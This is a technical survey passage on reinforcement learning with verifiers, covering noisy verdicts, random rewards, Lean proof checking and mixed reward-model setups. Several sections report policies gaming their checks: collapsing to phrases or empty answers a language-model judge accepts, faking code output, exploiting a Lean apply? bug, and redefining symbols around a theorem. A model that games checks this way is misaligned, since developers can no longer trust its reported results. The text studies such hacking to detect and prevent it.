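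The verifier's errors do more damage on hard prompts. At a true pass rate of 1%, the verifier passes 5.75% of answers, and only about one in seven of these is correct. The average update still points in the right direction, but the program needs many more samples to estimate that direction. The errors reduce the information that a verdict carries about correctness from 0.081 to 0.027 bits, compared with a reduction from 1 to 0.48 bits at a pass rate of 50%.

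*Rate or Fate?* (2026) builds a theory of training on the factor $J = 1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1$, where $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are the rates of the verifier's two kinds of error. When $J$ is positive, training makes right answers more likely on average. At zero the verdicts contain no information, and below zero training favours wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that its experiments on code generation agreed with this, although the two kinds of error were not equally harmful. At $J = 0.3$, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 for a verifier without errors.

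Other experiments in the survey show that a policy can improve despite a lot of random error in its rewards. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on competition problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the theory does not predict. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing every verdict in 15% of groups lowered scores by at most 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. A possible explanation is that advantages are zero when all answers in a group get the same verdict. Reversing all eight verdicts on eight wrong answers turns them into eight passes and leaves the advantages at zero, but reversing just one gives that wrong answer an advantage of +2.65.

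A developer who knows the error rates can try to correct for them by inverting the formula, which turns a pass into a reward of (1 − 0.05)/0.75 = 1.27 and a fail into −0.07. Cai and colleagues point out that GRPO's normalisation would undo this, so they multiply each answer's gradient directly by the corrected value. Their second method needs only the rate of false fails and gives a pass the weight $\rho_1 = 0.2$ and a fail the weight $\rho_1 - 1 = -0.8$. A right answer then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one of −0.75, so the policy learns by moving away from wrong answers.

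They tested both methods on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a false-pass rate of 20% and a false-fail rate of 5% or 45%, depending on how the policy formatted its answer. Training on the uncorrected verdicts lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. The first method raised it to 31.2% and the second to 31.9%.

The benefit was smaller with a real rule-based checker. A small language model re-examined some of the rejected answers to estimate how often the checker rejected correct ones. Across four models, the second method scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than training on the checker's verdicts alone. Using a language model as the only judge did worse than using the checker on all four models.

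### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

In practice, verifier errors are rarely random. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Test suites tend to err by accepting incorrect code, because they cover too few cases. For 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, an automated search found a known-wrong repair that passed every test. Proof checkers also have loopholes, which the next section covers.

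Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how such errors affect training. They used decimal arithmetic problems, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers are easy to check exactly. They deliberately added errors to the verifier and trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. With a correct verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

Systematic false fails only delayed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark, the policies learned to avoid the mark. In an extreme version of this test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen began answering in Chinese, while OLMo repeated English words until the language detector misclassified the text. Both then learned the arithmetic.

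Gupta and Joshi report that systematic false passes did lasting harm. When the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, it was passing nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. In almost every group, all the answers then received the same reward, so training stalled at a mediocre level. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. Accuracy with a correct verifier was 86%.

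The two words had such different effects because of what came with them. An answer that began with "Certainly" usually continued with sound arithmetic. To use the word "python", the policy wrote code that nothing executed, followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$, the average true advantage of the answers that contain it:

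$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i).$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers with the trigger, and $A^*$ is the advantage a correct verifier would have given. In the running example, a word that appears only in C and D has a conditional advantage of −1, and a word that appears in A and C has a conditional advantage of 0. Triggers that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage disappeared during training, because the policy seldom produced them and the true part of the reward discouraged them.

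The initial error rate predicted final accuracy poorly. In one test, the verifier accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but final accuracy was lower than with the full range, probably because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Using the correct verifier on every tenth step was enough to make a plateau temporary. Preventing the collapse required the correct verifier on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger along with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then passed every response and contributed no gradient, so all further learning came from the steps that used the correct verifier.

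These triggers were artificial, and natural errors can be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models on programming tasks whose tests were too weak. False passes raised the training reward, and close to half of this undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. But the share of false passes did not grow during training in any family, and accuracy on held-out tests hardly changed. The errors were concentrated in particular tasks, and the policies apparently found no trick that worked across them.

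Policies do learn such tricks when the verifier is a language model. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as an answer. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The policies that Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores also ended up writing nothing, so using pass-or-fail verdicts instead doesn't prevent this failure if some easily produced text reliably earns a pass.

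### Rewards unrelated to correctness

Some models improve even when the reward is random. Gupta and Joshi recount that Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

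A random reward should produce no learning on average, because it acts like a baseline. Individual runs can still drift, but the drift would favour right answers only if something biased it that way.

Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping makes random updates favour whatever the model already tends to do. It leaves rare tokens little room to gain probability, whereas a token with a probability of 0.9 can reach 1 without hitting the clipping limit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tends to reason in the style of computer code, which often leads it to the right answer. A model without a similarly useful tendency would not benefit.

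*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account. It holds that clipping under random rewards mainly reduces the policy's entropy. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it finds that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal. It also reports gains for models outside the Qwen family and attributes them to model strength, since a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident.

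Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest of the text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore introduced a new benchmark, on which only correct rewards gave stable gains. It also found that the base model's accuracy depended so strongly on the prompt format that its starting score probably understated its ability. So part of the apparent gain may come from the policy adapting to the format rather than improving at mathematics.

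Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation either. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that rewarding only incorrect answers produced large gains in Qwen3-8B, which showed weaker signs of memorisation than Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The same reward produced no gains in Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, removed the possibility of memorised answers by generating new arithmetic problems. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun to add more curated and task-focused text. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, and the researchers assigned random rewards to them. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, 16 times each:

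| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the difference comes from the model and not from which answers happened to earn a reward. Mao and colleagues conclude that random updates can bring out an ability the model already has but does not yet use reliably. They also tested prompts in which random tokens replaced the questions, so the policy could not have learned any arithmetic from them. A slightly later checkpoint's score rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, and hardly changed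 without it.

However, the best runs give too favourable an impression. In the second row of the table, the run that reached 80.0% gained 66.5 points, which accounts for 4.2 points of the 4.5-point average gain. The other 15 runs barely improved on average. Identifying the successful run also requires a test with known answers, so random rewards cannot replace a verifier.

Researchers therefore still disagree about why some gains failed to transfer between model families, but all the explanations depend on what a model had learned before reinforcement learning began. This affects the evidence on credit assignment too, since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy use a Qwen model. Researchers tested OAR and PURE, for example, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Comparing two methods on the same model is safer than comparing one method with the untrained model, because both methods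 start with the same habits and memorised problems. But a method could still score higher by strengthening those habits faster, without assigning credit more accurately. Control runs with random rewards or shuffled token weights can detect this, as can tests on problems written after the model's training data was collected.

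## Proof assistants: from one verdict to credit for each tactic

A *proof assistant* checks every line of a proof, because the whole argument is in a formal language, whereas an answer matcher checks only the last line of a solution. All the systems in this section use the proof assistant Lean. Its verdict on a finished proof is still pass or fail, but it also reports what each line did and where the first mistake occurred. A training program can use these reports to assign credit within a proof without step labels or a process reward model.

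### What Lean reports

A proof in Lean starts from a *goal*, the statement to prove. The author writes *tactics*, commands that each transform the open goals, until no goal remains. The tactics build a complete logical derivation, and Lean's trusted core, the *kernel*, checks it.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, print Lean's report on a short proof. The line y = −3x + 5 moves down by 3 units, and the proof must show that the result is −3x + 2. Three tactics are enough:

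| Tactic | Effect | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | for every x, y(x) − 3 = −3x + 2 |
| `intro x` | fixes an arbitrary x | y(x) − 3 = −3x + 2 |
| `rw [h]` | replaces y by its formula | (−3x + 5) − 3 = −3x + 2 |
| `ring` | does the algebra | none |

The report also gives the character positions at which each tactic starts and ends, so the training program can match tactics to tokens.

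If a tactic fails, Lean returns the position of the error and a message. In another of their examples, the policy had to prove that an irrational number times a nonzero rational number y is irrational. It applied a lemma using the fact that y is nonzero as a real number, but the lemma needed the fact that y is nonzero as a rational number, so Lean returned a type mismatch error.

A proof can also fail because goals remain open after every tactic has run without error. An incomplete proof can still compile if it contains `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing argument that Lean accepts with a warning. The Kimina Lean Server, which *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) uses as its source of reward, therefore returns the success status, error messages and any use of `sorry`.

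The policy could still correct the false product in answer C, but a faulty tactic in a complete Lean proof stays in the file and makes the proof fail whatever comes next. The value therefore drops to exactly zero at the first error. The absence of an error is less informative, since it shows that a tactic was legitimate but not that it helped.

### AlphaProof: search before learning

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proved three of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). AlphaProof writes proofs one tactic at a time. Its 3-billion-parameter network takes the current proof state, made up of goals and hypotheses, and returns candidate tactics and an estimate of that state's value.

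Every tactic earns a reward of −1, so the value of a state is minus the number of tactics still needed. If a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, the value is the minimum over the subgoals, which is the value of the longest branch. Suppose one tactic leaves subgoals that need 3 and 5 more tactics, and another leaves two that need 4 each. With the minimum, the returns are −1 − 5 = −6 and −1 − 4 = −5, so the even split is better. Adding the subgoal values instead would give −9 for both. Hubert and colleagues chose the minimum because it encourages subgoals of balanced difficulty.

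The network guides a tree search. From each state, the search follows the tactic $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c(s)\,\pi^{1/\tau}(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \gamma^{-V(s,a)-1}.$$

Here $V(s,a)$ is the search's current value estimate, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the tactic, $\pi$ is the network's probability for it, $\tau$ is a temperature and $c(s)$ sets the weight of exploration. The formula for $Q$ converts the number of remaining tactics into a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, one remaining tactic gives 1 and six give 0.59.

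Suppose the search has tried one tactic nine times and another not at all. The first has $Q$ = 0.59 and probability 0.5, and the second has $Q$ = 0.5 and probability 0.2. With $c$ and $\tau$ set to 1, the first scores 0.59 + 0.5 × 3/10 = 0.74 and the second scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1, so the search tries the second next. At a state with several subgoals, the proof needs all of them, so the search replaces $Q$ with $1 - Q$ to favour the subgoal that looks hardest.

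Lean runs every candidate tactic immediately, and the search discards those that fail. The environment can also save and later restore a proof state, which many agent tasks do not allow.

Once the search finds a proof, the program stores each of its tactics together with the state in which the tactic was applicable. The policy then trains on these pairs with a cross-entropy loss,

$$-\log \pi_\theta(\text{tactic} \mid \text{state}),$$

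which is ordinary supervised learning. The value part of the network learns to predict the return from each state. Nine-tenths of each batch comes from a store of such proofs, and one-tenth from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Failed attempts contribute nothing.

This method is expert iteration with a search, not a policy gradient. It computes no advantage for each tactic and gives every tactic in a stored proof the same weight. It also differs from REINFORCE on passing answers, because the proofs come from the search rather than from the policy alone, and some come from earlier versions of the network. The rewards of −1 affect the policy only indirectly, by training the value estimates that guide the search towards short proofs.

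Most of the credit assignment therefore happens before the weight update. A search may try thousands of tactics and find a proof that uses a dozen of them. Only those dozen become training data, so the policy never learns from the dead ends, even if every tactic in them was valid.

A problem supplies no data if the search finds nothing. During the main training run, AlphaProof could move on to other problems, since it had about 80 million formal statements to try to prove or disprove. For a single hard problem, a language model generates hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof trains on those it can solve. It solved 43.7% of past non-geometry IMO problems with 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's TPU chips, and 58.3% with 500 TPU days of this extra training per problem. These results come from the whole system, so they do not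 isolate the effect of its credit assignment.

AlphaProof also checks each finished proof separately. During the search, its environment uses private axioms for convenience. One closes subgoals that the search has set aside. Another, which helps to turn a statement into its negation, has the type $(\alpha \to \text{False}) \to \alpha$, meaning that any statement follows if assuming it leads to a contradiction. Applied to a false statement, this axiom proves a contradiction, from which anything follows. The final check therefore runs the complete file through standard Lean and confirms that the proof depends only on Lean's three usual axioms.

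### Tactic credit inside GRPO

Many other provers generate a whole proof at once and train on the proof assistant's verdict on it. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) adds credit for each tactic to GRPO.

If the proof passes, every tactic scores 1. If it fails with its first error at tactic $j$, the tactics before $j$ score −0.05, and tactic $j$ and all later ones score −0.1. Kim and Yun call this rule *first-error propagation*. The later tactics score −0.1 even if Lean finds no error in them, because they continue an invalid proof.

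The program subtracts the group's pass rate $\bar R$ from the score and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of the tactic. With $r_{i,k}$ for the score of tactic $k$ in proof $i$, the advantage of token $t$ in that tactic is

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)} + \mathbf{1}[t \text{ is the first token of tactic } k]\,\big(r_{i,k} - \bar R\big).$$

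The first token usually belongs to the tactic's keyword, such as `intro` or `apply`, which determines what the rest of the tactic can do.

Suppose that one of four proofs passes, and that one of the failed proofs has five tactics and its first error at the third. The pass rate is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433, so the GRPO part of the failed proof's advantage is −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The first tokens also get −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30 before the error and −0.1 − 0.25 = −0.35 from the error onwards:

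| Tactic | Score | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, valid | −0.05 | −0.88 | −0.58 |
| 2, valid | −0.05 | −0.88 | −0.58 |
| 3, first error | −0.10 | −0.93 | −0.58 |
| 4, after the error | −0.10 | −0.93 | −0.58 |
| 5, after the error | −0.10 | −0.93 | −0.58 |

Dividing by $n-1$ in the standard deviation would change −0.88, −0.93 and −0.58 to −0.80, −0.85 and −0.50. In the passing proof, the first tokens get +2.48 and the others +1.73.

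In a failed proof, Kim and Yun's formulas give the valid tactics before the error more negative credit than plain GRPO does, although they write that their method does not penalise those tactics. The position of the error changes the advantage by only 0.05. The method's larger effect is to strengthen the update at the first token of every tactic, in the direction of the verdict on the whole proof.

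When all four proofs fail, the GRPO part is zero but the tactic part is not. The first token of each tactic gets −0.05 before the error and −0.10 from the error onwards, so the group contributes a small gradient, whereas plain GRPO would get none from it. This gradient makes every sampled tactic less likely, and favours valid ones only by penalising them less.

The method is motivated by potential-based shaping but has no formal guarantee. The same opening tactic scores 1 in a proof that passes and −0.05 in one that fails, so its score is not the change in a potential that depends only on the proof prefix.

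### How much the position of the error helped

Kim and Yun trained STP-Lean, an existing prover with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 statements, with four proofs per statement and 15 seconds for Lean to check each one. They tested it on MiniF2F, a set of school competition problems, and ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises. A problem counts as solved if any of the 32 or 64 sampled proofs passes. The table gives the percentage solved, with standard deviations:

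| Model | MiniF2F, 32 samples | MiniF2F, 64 samples | ProofNet, 32 samples | ProofNet, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean | 55.9 ± 0.2 | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 17.2 ± 0.0 | 19.1 ± 0.4 |
| With GRPO | 55.7 ± 1.0 | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 17.4 ± 0.6 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| With GRPO and tactic credit | 57.1 ± 0.8 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 18.6 ± 0.3 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |

With 64 samples, the full method scored 2.5 points higher than the starting model on MiniF2F and the same on ProofNet. GRPO alone accounts for 1.2 of the 2.5 points, which leaves 1.3 for the tactic credit, or about three of the 244 problems in MiniF2F's test set. A second prover, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, improved from 57.2% to 57.8% on MiniF2F and from 17.7% to 18.5% on ProofNet, also with 64 samples.

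Removing or changing one part at a time shows where the gain comes from. These are the results for STP-Lean with 64 samples:

| Version | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| Penalty of −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 58.7 ± 0.8 | 18.1 ± 0.6 |
| No first-error propagation | 58.2 ± 0.7 | 18.3 ± 0.3 |
| Tactic credit on all tokens of the tactic | 57.8 ± 0.7 | 18.1 ± 0.8 |
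| Tactic credit on the last token | 57.5 ± 0.6 | 17.7 ± 0.5 |
| No subtraction of the pass rate | 57.4 ± 0.7 | 18.3 ± 0.5 |
| Tactic credit on first and high-entropy tokens | 57.1 ± 0.5 | 18.5 ± 0.3 |
| Tactic credit without the GRPO part | 56.8 ± 0.6 | 17.9 ± 0.8 |

In the second row, every tactic in a failed proof gets the same penalty, so the reward doesn't indicate where the error was. This version still scored 58.7% on MiniF2F, compared with 57.9% for GRPO, and with 32 samples it scored 57.7%, higher than the full method. The gain on MiniF2F may therefore come mostly from the extra weight on first tokens. On ProofNet, distinguishing valid from faulty tactics added about one percentage point at both sample sizes, or about two of the 186 problems.

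Where the tactic credit was placed mattered more. With 64 samples on MiniF2F, every version that did not put it on the first token alone scored no better than GRPO. Increasing the penalty applied from the error onwards to −0.5 did not help either, leaving the MiniF2F result at 59.2%.

These differences are small. The standard deviations are mostly between 0.3 and 0.8 points, but they accompany results from each run's final checkpoint, with no stated number of repeated training runs, so the true uncertainty may be larger. The results make tactic credit promising, but they are weak evidence that Lean's error positions help.

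Those positions measure correctness but not progress, in the terms used for process reward models. One of the trained model's failures, on a 2019 IMO problem, shows the difference. The problem asks for all functions on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results and then called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic. That tactic cannot handle an unknown function, so Lean reported the first error there. The nine substitutions were all valid, but they brought the proof no closer to completion.

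### Finer rewards for proofs that pass

Ji and colleagues also tried to extract more from Lean's report than pass or fail, using the Kimina prover, which has 7 billion parameters. They tested three additions to the reward. One depends on the number of tactics in the proof. Another averages a score for how much work each tactic automates, so that `ring` scores more than a manual rewrite. The last measures the drop in the number of open goals:

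$$\max\Big(0,\ 1 - \frac{g_{\text{after}}}{g_{\text{before}}}\Big).$$

A tactic that closes the only goal gets 1, and a tactic that closes one of two goals gets 0.5. A tactic that splits one goal into two easier ones gets 0, even if the split is the main idea of the proof.

| Reward | MiniF2F, 32 samples |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 63.1% |
| Pass or fail | 68.4% |
| Pass or fail, plus number of tactics | 69.2% |
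| Pass or fail, plus automation | 68.0% |
| Pass or fail, plus drop in goals | 67.2% |

Two of the three additions did slightly worse than the verdict alone. Each addition changed the result by only one to three problems out of 244, and Ji and colleagues give no error bars, so none of them clearly helped or hurt.

This does not contradict Kim and Yun's result, because in the experiment only proofs that passed earned the additions, which went into the reward for the whole proof. The additions could make the policy prefer one passing proof to another, but they gave it no information about which tactic caused a proof to fail.

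### Learning from the error text

A penalty discards most of the information in an error message. In the proof about irrational numbers, it would make the wrong argument less likely without indicating the right one, even though Lean's message includes the type of argument Lean expected.

Ji and colleagues therefore put Lean's error message into the policy's context. The policy writes a proof and Lean checks it. If the proof fails, the policy reads the message and writes a new version. Training rewards the final outcome and leaves the message's tokens out of the loss, since the policy did not write them.

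With 32 samples on MiniF2F, this raised the Kimina prover's success rate from 63.1% to 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for reinforcement learning without messages. The trained model's first attempts alone solved 64.7%, so the advantage over ordinary training came from revising proofs, which takes extra computation, rather than from better first attempts. A stronger prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, improved from 75.6% to 76.6%.

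*Self-distillation* from feedback aims to improve the model's first attempt. The program shows the model its failed proof and Lean's message, and records the probabilities it now gives each token. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without seeing the message. Suppose the message changes the model's probability for the wrong argument from 0.6 to 0.1, and for the right one from 0.3 to 0.8. Training then moves probability from the wrong argument to the right one at the position where the choice occurred. OPPO, described earlier, similarly compares a model's probabilities with and without the correct answer in the prompt. The quality of the targets is limited by how well the model understands the message.

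Two 2026 papers on Lean each use half of this idea. *Pythagoras-Prover* uses self-distillation but not error messages. A teacher model writes complete proofs of altered versions of known statements, and the prover trains on these proofs. The paper reports that GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward brought only marginal gains, and that training on preference pairs derived from Lean's verdicts was unstable.

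*Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) uses error messages but not self-distillation. Public collections of proofs contain few failed attempts, so the method introduces plausible mistakes into correct proofs and records Lean's messages. A model then learns by supervised training to diagnose and repair the mistakes. The correct proof is always available as a target, but the artificial mistakes may differ from those a prover makes.

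### The rewards of current provers

Most of these provers still train on the verdict for a whole proof. *Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of Ji and colleagues' system, samples 32 proofs per theorem and uses GRPO with one reward for success and a penalty for any failure. It uses the position of the first error only to prepare training data. It cuts a failed proof at that point, samples new endings until one passes, and then has a language model write an explanation that leads from the mistake to the correction.

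*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that Goedel-Code-Prover, which proves that programs meet their specifications, breaks a theorem into subgoals, uses a measure of progress to compare possible decompositions, and trains with GRPO on Lean's verdicts. In August 2026, *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* still listed process reward models grounded in the verifier as future work. Tactic-level credit is therefore still experimental, even though every Lean check already provides the necessary information.

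### What the checker cannot catch

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement means what its author intended. Translating mathematics into Lean is error-prone. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a careless translation can make a true claim about differences false. If a translation contains contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, so the policy can earn the reward without doing the intended mathematics.

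Hubert and colleagues had experts judge their automatic translator on 50 IMO problems. It translated 60% correctly, including 81% for algebra and 33% for combinatorics. They argue that a wrong translation is still a usable training problem, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove the formal statement anyway. Lean's verdict is still correct for that statement. A wrong translation matters much more when the result must answer the original question, so experts translated the 2024 IMO problems by hand.

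Faults in the checking set-up are more dangerous during training, because the policy can earn rewards by exploiting them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes several. A file that adds a statement as an axiom can "prove" it by citing the axiom. The tactic `native_decide` relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and bugs in the compiler have produced proofs of contradictions. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, the tactic `apply?`, which searches the library for a suitable lemma, could report success without a kernel-checked theorem or the usual warning about `sorry`.

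*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* cites a report by DeepSeek that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B exploited this last fault, producing invalid proofs with `apply?` that Lean 4.9.0 accepted. Kim and Yun used a preliminary release of Lean 4.9.0, and Ji and colleagues used the full release, with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B as one of their starting models. Whether the fault affected either set of results is unknown. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends patched versions of Lean, a check of the axioms behind each proof, and equally strict checks in the training reward. It also points to `comparator`, a checking tool from the Lean community that allows only a conservative set of axioms and blocks unsafe tactics.

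*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes how its developers caught a policy exploiting their checks during training and corrected the reward. The share of training proofs that passed had surged around step 80. The reward function checked that the file compiled and that the target theorem still had the same definition, but the policy could edit everything around the theorem and add its own commands and helper definitions. Such additions can change what a theorem means without changing its text, for example by redefining the symbol ≤ for the numbers in question. A check of axioms alone would miss this trick, because the proof is valid for the altered meaning.

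The developers wrote a parser that converts each proof into a syntax tree and checks it for forbidden components. They added this check to the reward function and resumed training from step 80 instead of continuing with the policy that had learned to cheat. The repaired reward suppressed the cheating, and the pass rate no longer surged. Resuming from the earlier step was probably safer, since Egashira and colleagues found that learned cheating usually persists even when the rewards are partly corrected.

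## Using a reward model and a verifier together

Developers combine a verifier with a reward model because each has limitations on its own. A verifier can score only answers that a program can check, and it gives a clear solution and a muddled one the same reward if both reach the right number. A reward model can score any answer, but a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes.

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, compared the two kinds of judge on 250 maths problems whose answers are awkward to check. Three language models each answered every problem. The reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, has 7 billion parameters and counts as accepting an answer if its score reaches a threshold:

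| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict answer matcher | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| More flexible answer matcher | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

Training on the reward model alone made its false acceptances much more harmful. On problems hard to verify, the average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150. The same reward model did not cause this collapse on problems that were easy to verify.

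### A separate judge for each kind of prompt

The simplest way to combine a reward model and a verifier is to score the answers to each prompt with only one of them. GRPO compares answers only with others to the same prompt, so it never compares a reward model's score with a verifier's, and its normalisation puts both on a common scale. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which using verifiers for closed-form problems and graders for open-ended questions together worked better than using either alone.

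*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report on its reasoning model, describes such a division. In the second stage of reinforcement learning, rules scored mathematics, code and logic, and reward models scored general prompts. One reward model learned helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared. A second learned safety from 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe. The report writes the reward as a sum:

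$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}.$$

The first two terms apply to different prompts, so a reward model's score never offsets a failed answer check. The third term is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. DeepSeek added it to stop the model from mixing languages, though it slightly reduced performance.

The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. But because credit was uniform, its score still affected the reasoning. Only the last 400 of this stage's 1,700 training steps used general prompts and preference rewards, because training on them for longer risked teaching the policy to exploit the reward model. The method description doesn't give the weights of the three terms or the proportions of the different prompts, so the balance between the reward models and the verifier is unclear.

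Separate prompts do not fix either judge's weakness on its own prompts. For that, both judges have to score the same answer.

### Why a plain sum can reward the wrong answer

The obvious way to use both scores is to add them, with a weight $w$ on the verifier:

$$R = w\,R_{\text{verifier}} + R_{\text{model}}.$$

Suppose that the reward model overrates answer C, which is wrong but fluently written. With $w = 1$, the sums and GRPO's advantages are:

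| Answer | Verifier | Reward model | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.07 |
| B | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.49 |
| C | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | +1.62 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.06 |

The update makes C more likely and both right answers less likely. The reward model has more influence on the result because its scores vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.98 compared with the verifier's 0.5. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, gives this as a general reason to normalise rewards before adding them.

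A larger weight would help, since both right answers rank above C once $w$ exceeds 2.5. But a reward model's scores have no fixed limit, so no weight ensures that right answers rank above wrong ones on every prompt, and a very large weight makes the reward model almost irrelevant.

Tao and colleagues tested weighted sums in which the verifier had 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight. Average accuracy on four easily checked benchmarks was 57.6%, 58.7% and 55.9%, compared with 58.3% for training on the verifier alone, so even the best weighting added only 0.4 percentage points. If the reward model's scores entered the sum unscaled, then even at a 90% verifier weight, a response that failed the verifier could outscore one that passed if the reward model scored it more than 9 points higher.

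### Normalising each reward before adding

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward within the group first and add the results afterwards. For answer $i$ and rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$ with weights $w_k$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, \frac{R_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(R_k)}{\mathrm{std}(R_k)}.$$

The program then normalises these advantages across the whole batch, so that they do not grow with the number of rewards.

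GDPO is motivated by the fact that GRPO discards distinctions between combinations of rewards. Suppose there are two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, and the first answer fails both. GRPO gives the answers advantages of −1 and +1 whether the second answer passes one or both. GDPO gives them −1 and +1 if the second answer passes one, and −2 and +2 if it passes both.

With equal weights, GDPO loses the differences between three answers that earn 1, 1, 0 from one reward and 0, 0, 1 from the other, though Liu and colleagues also claim that it preserves them. The normalised rewards are exact opposites, so they add up to zero.

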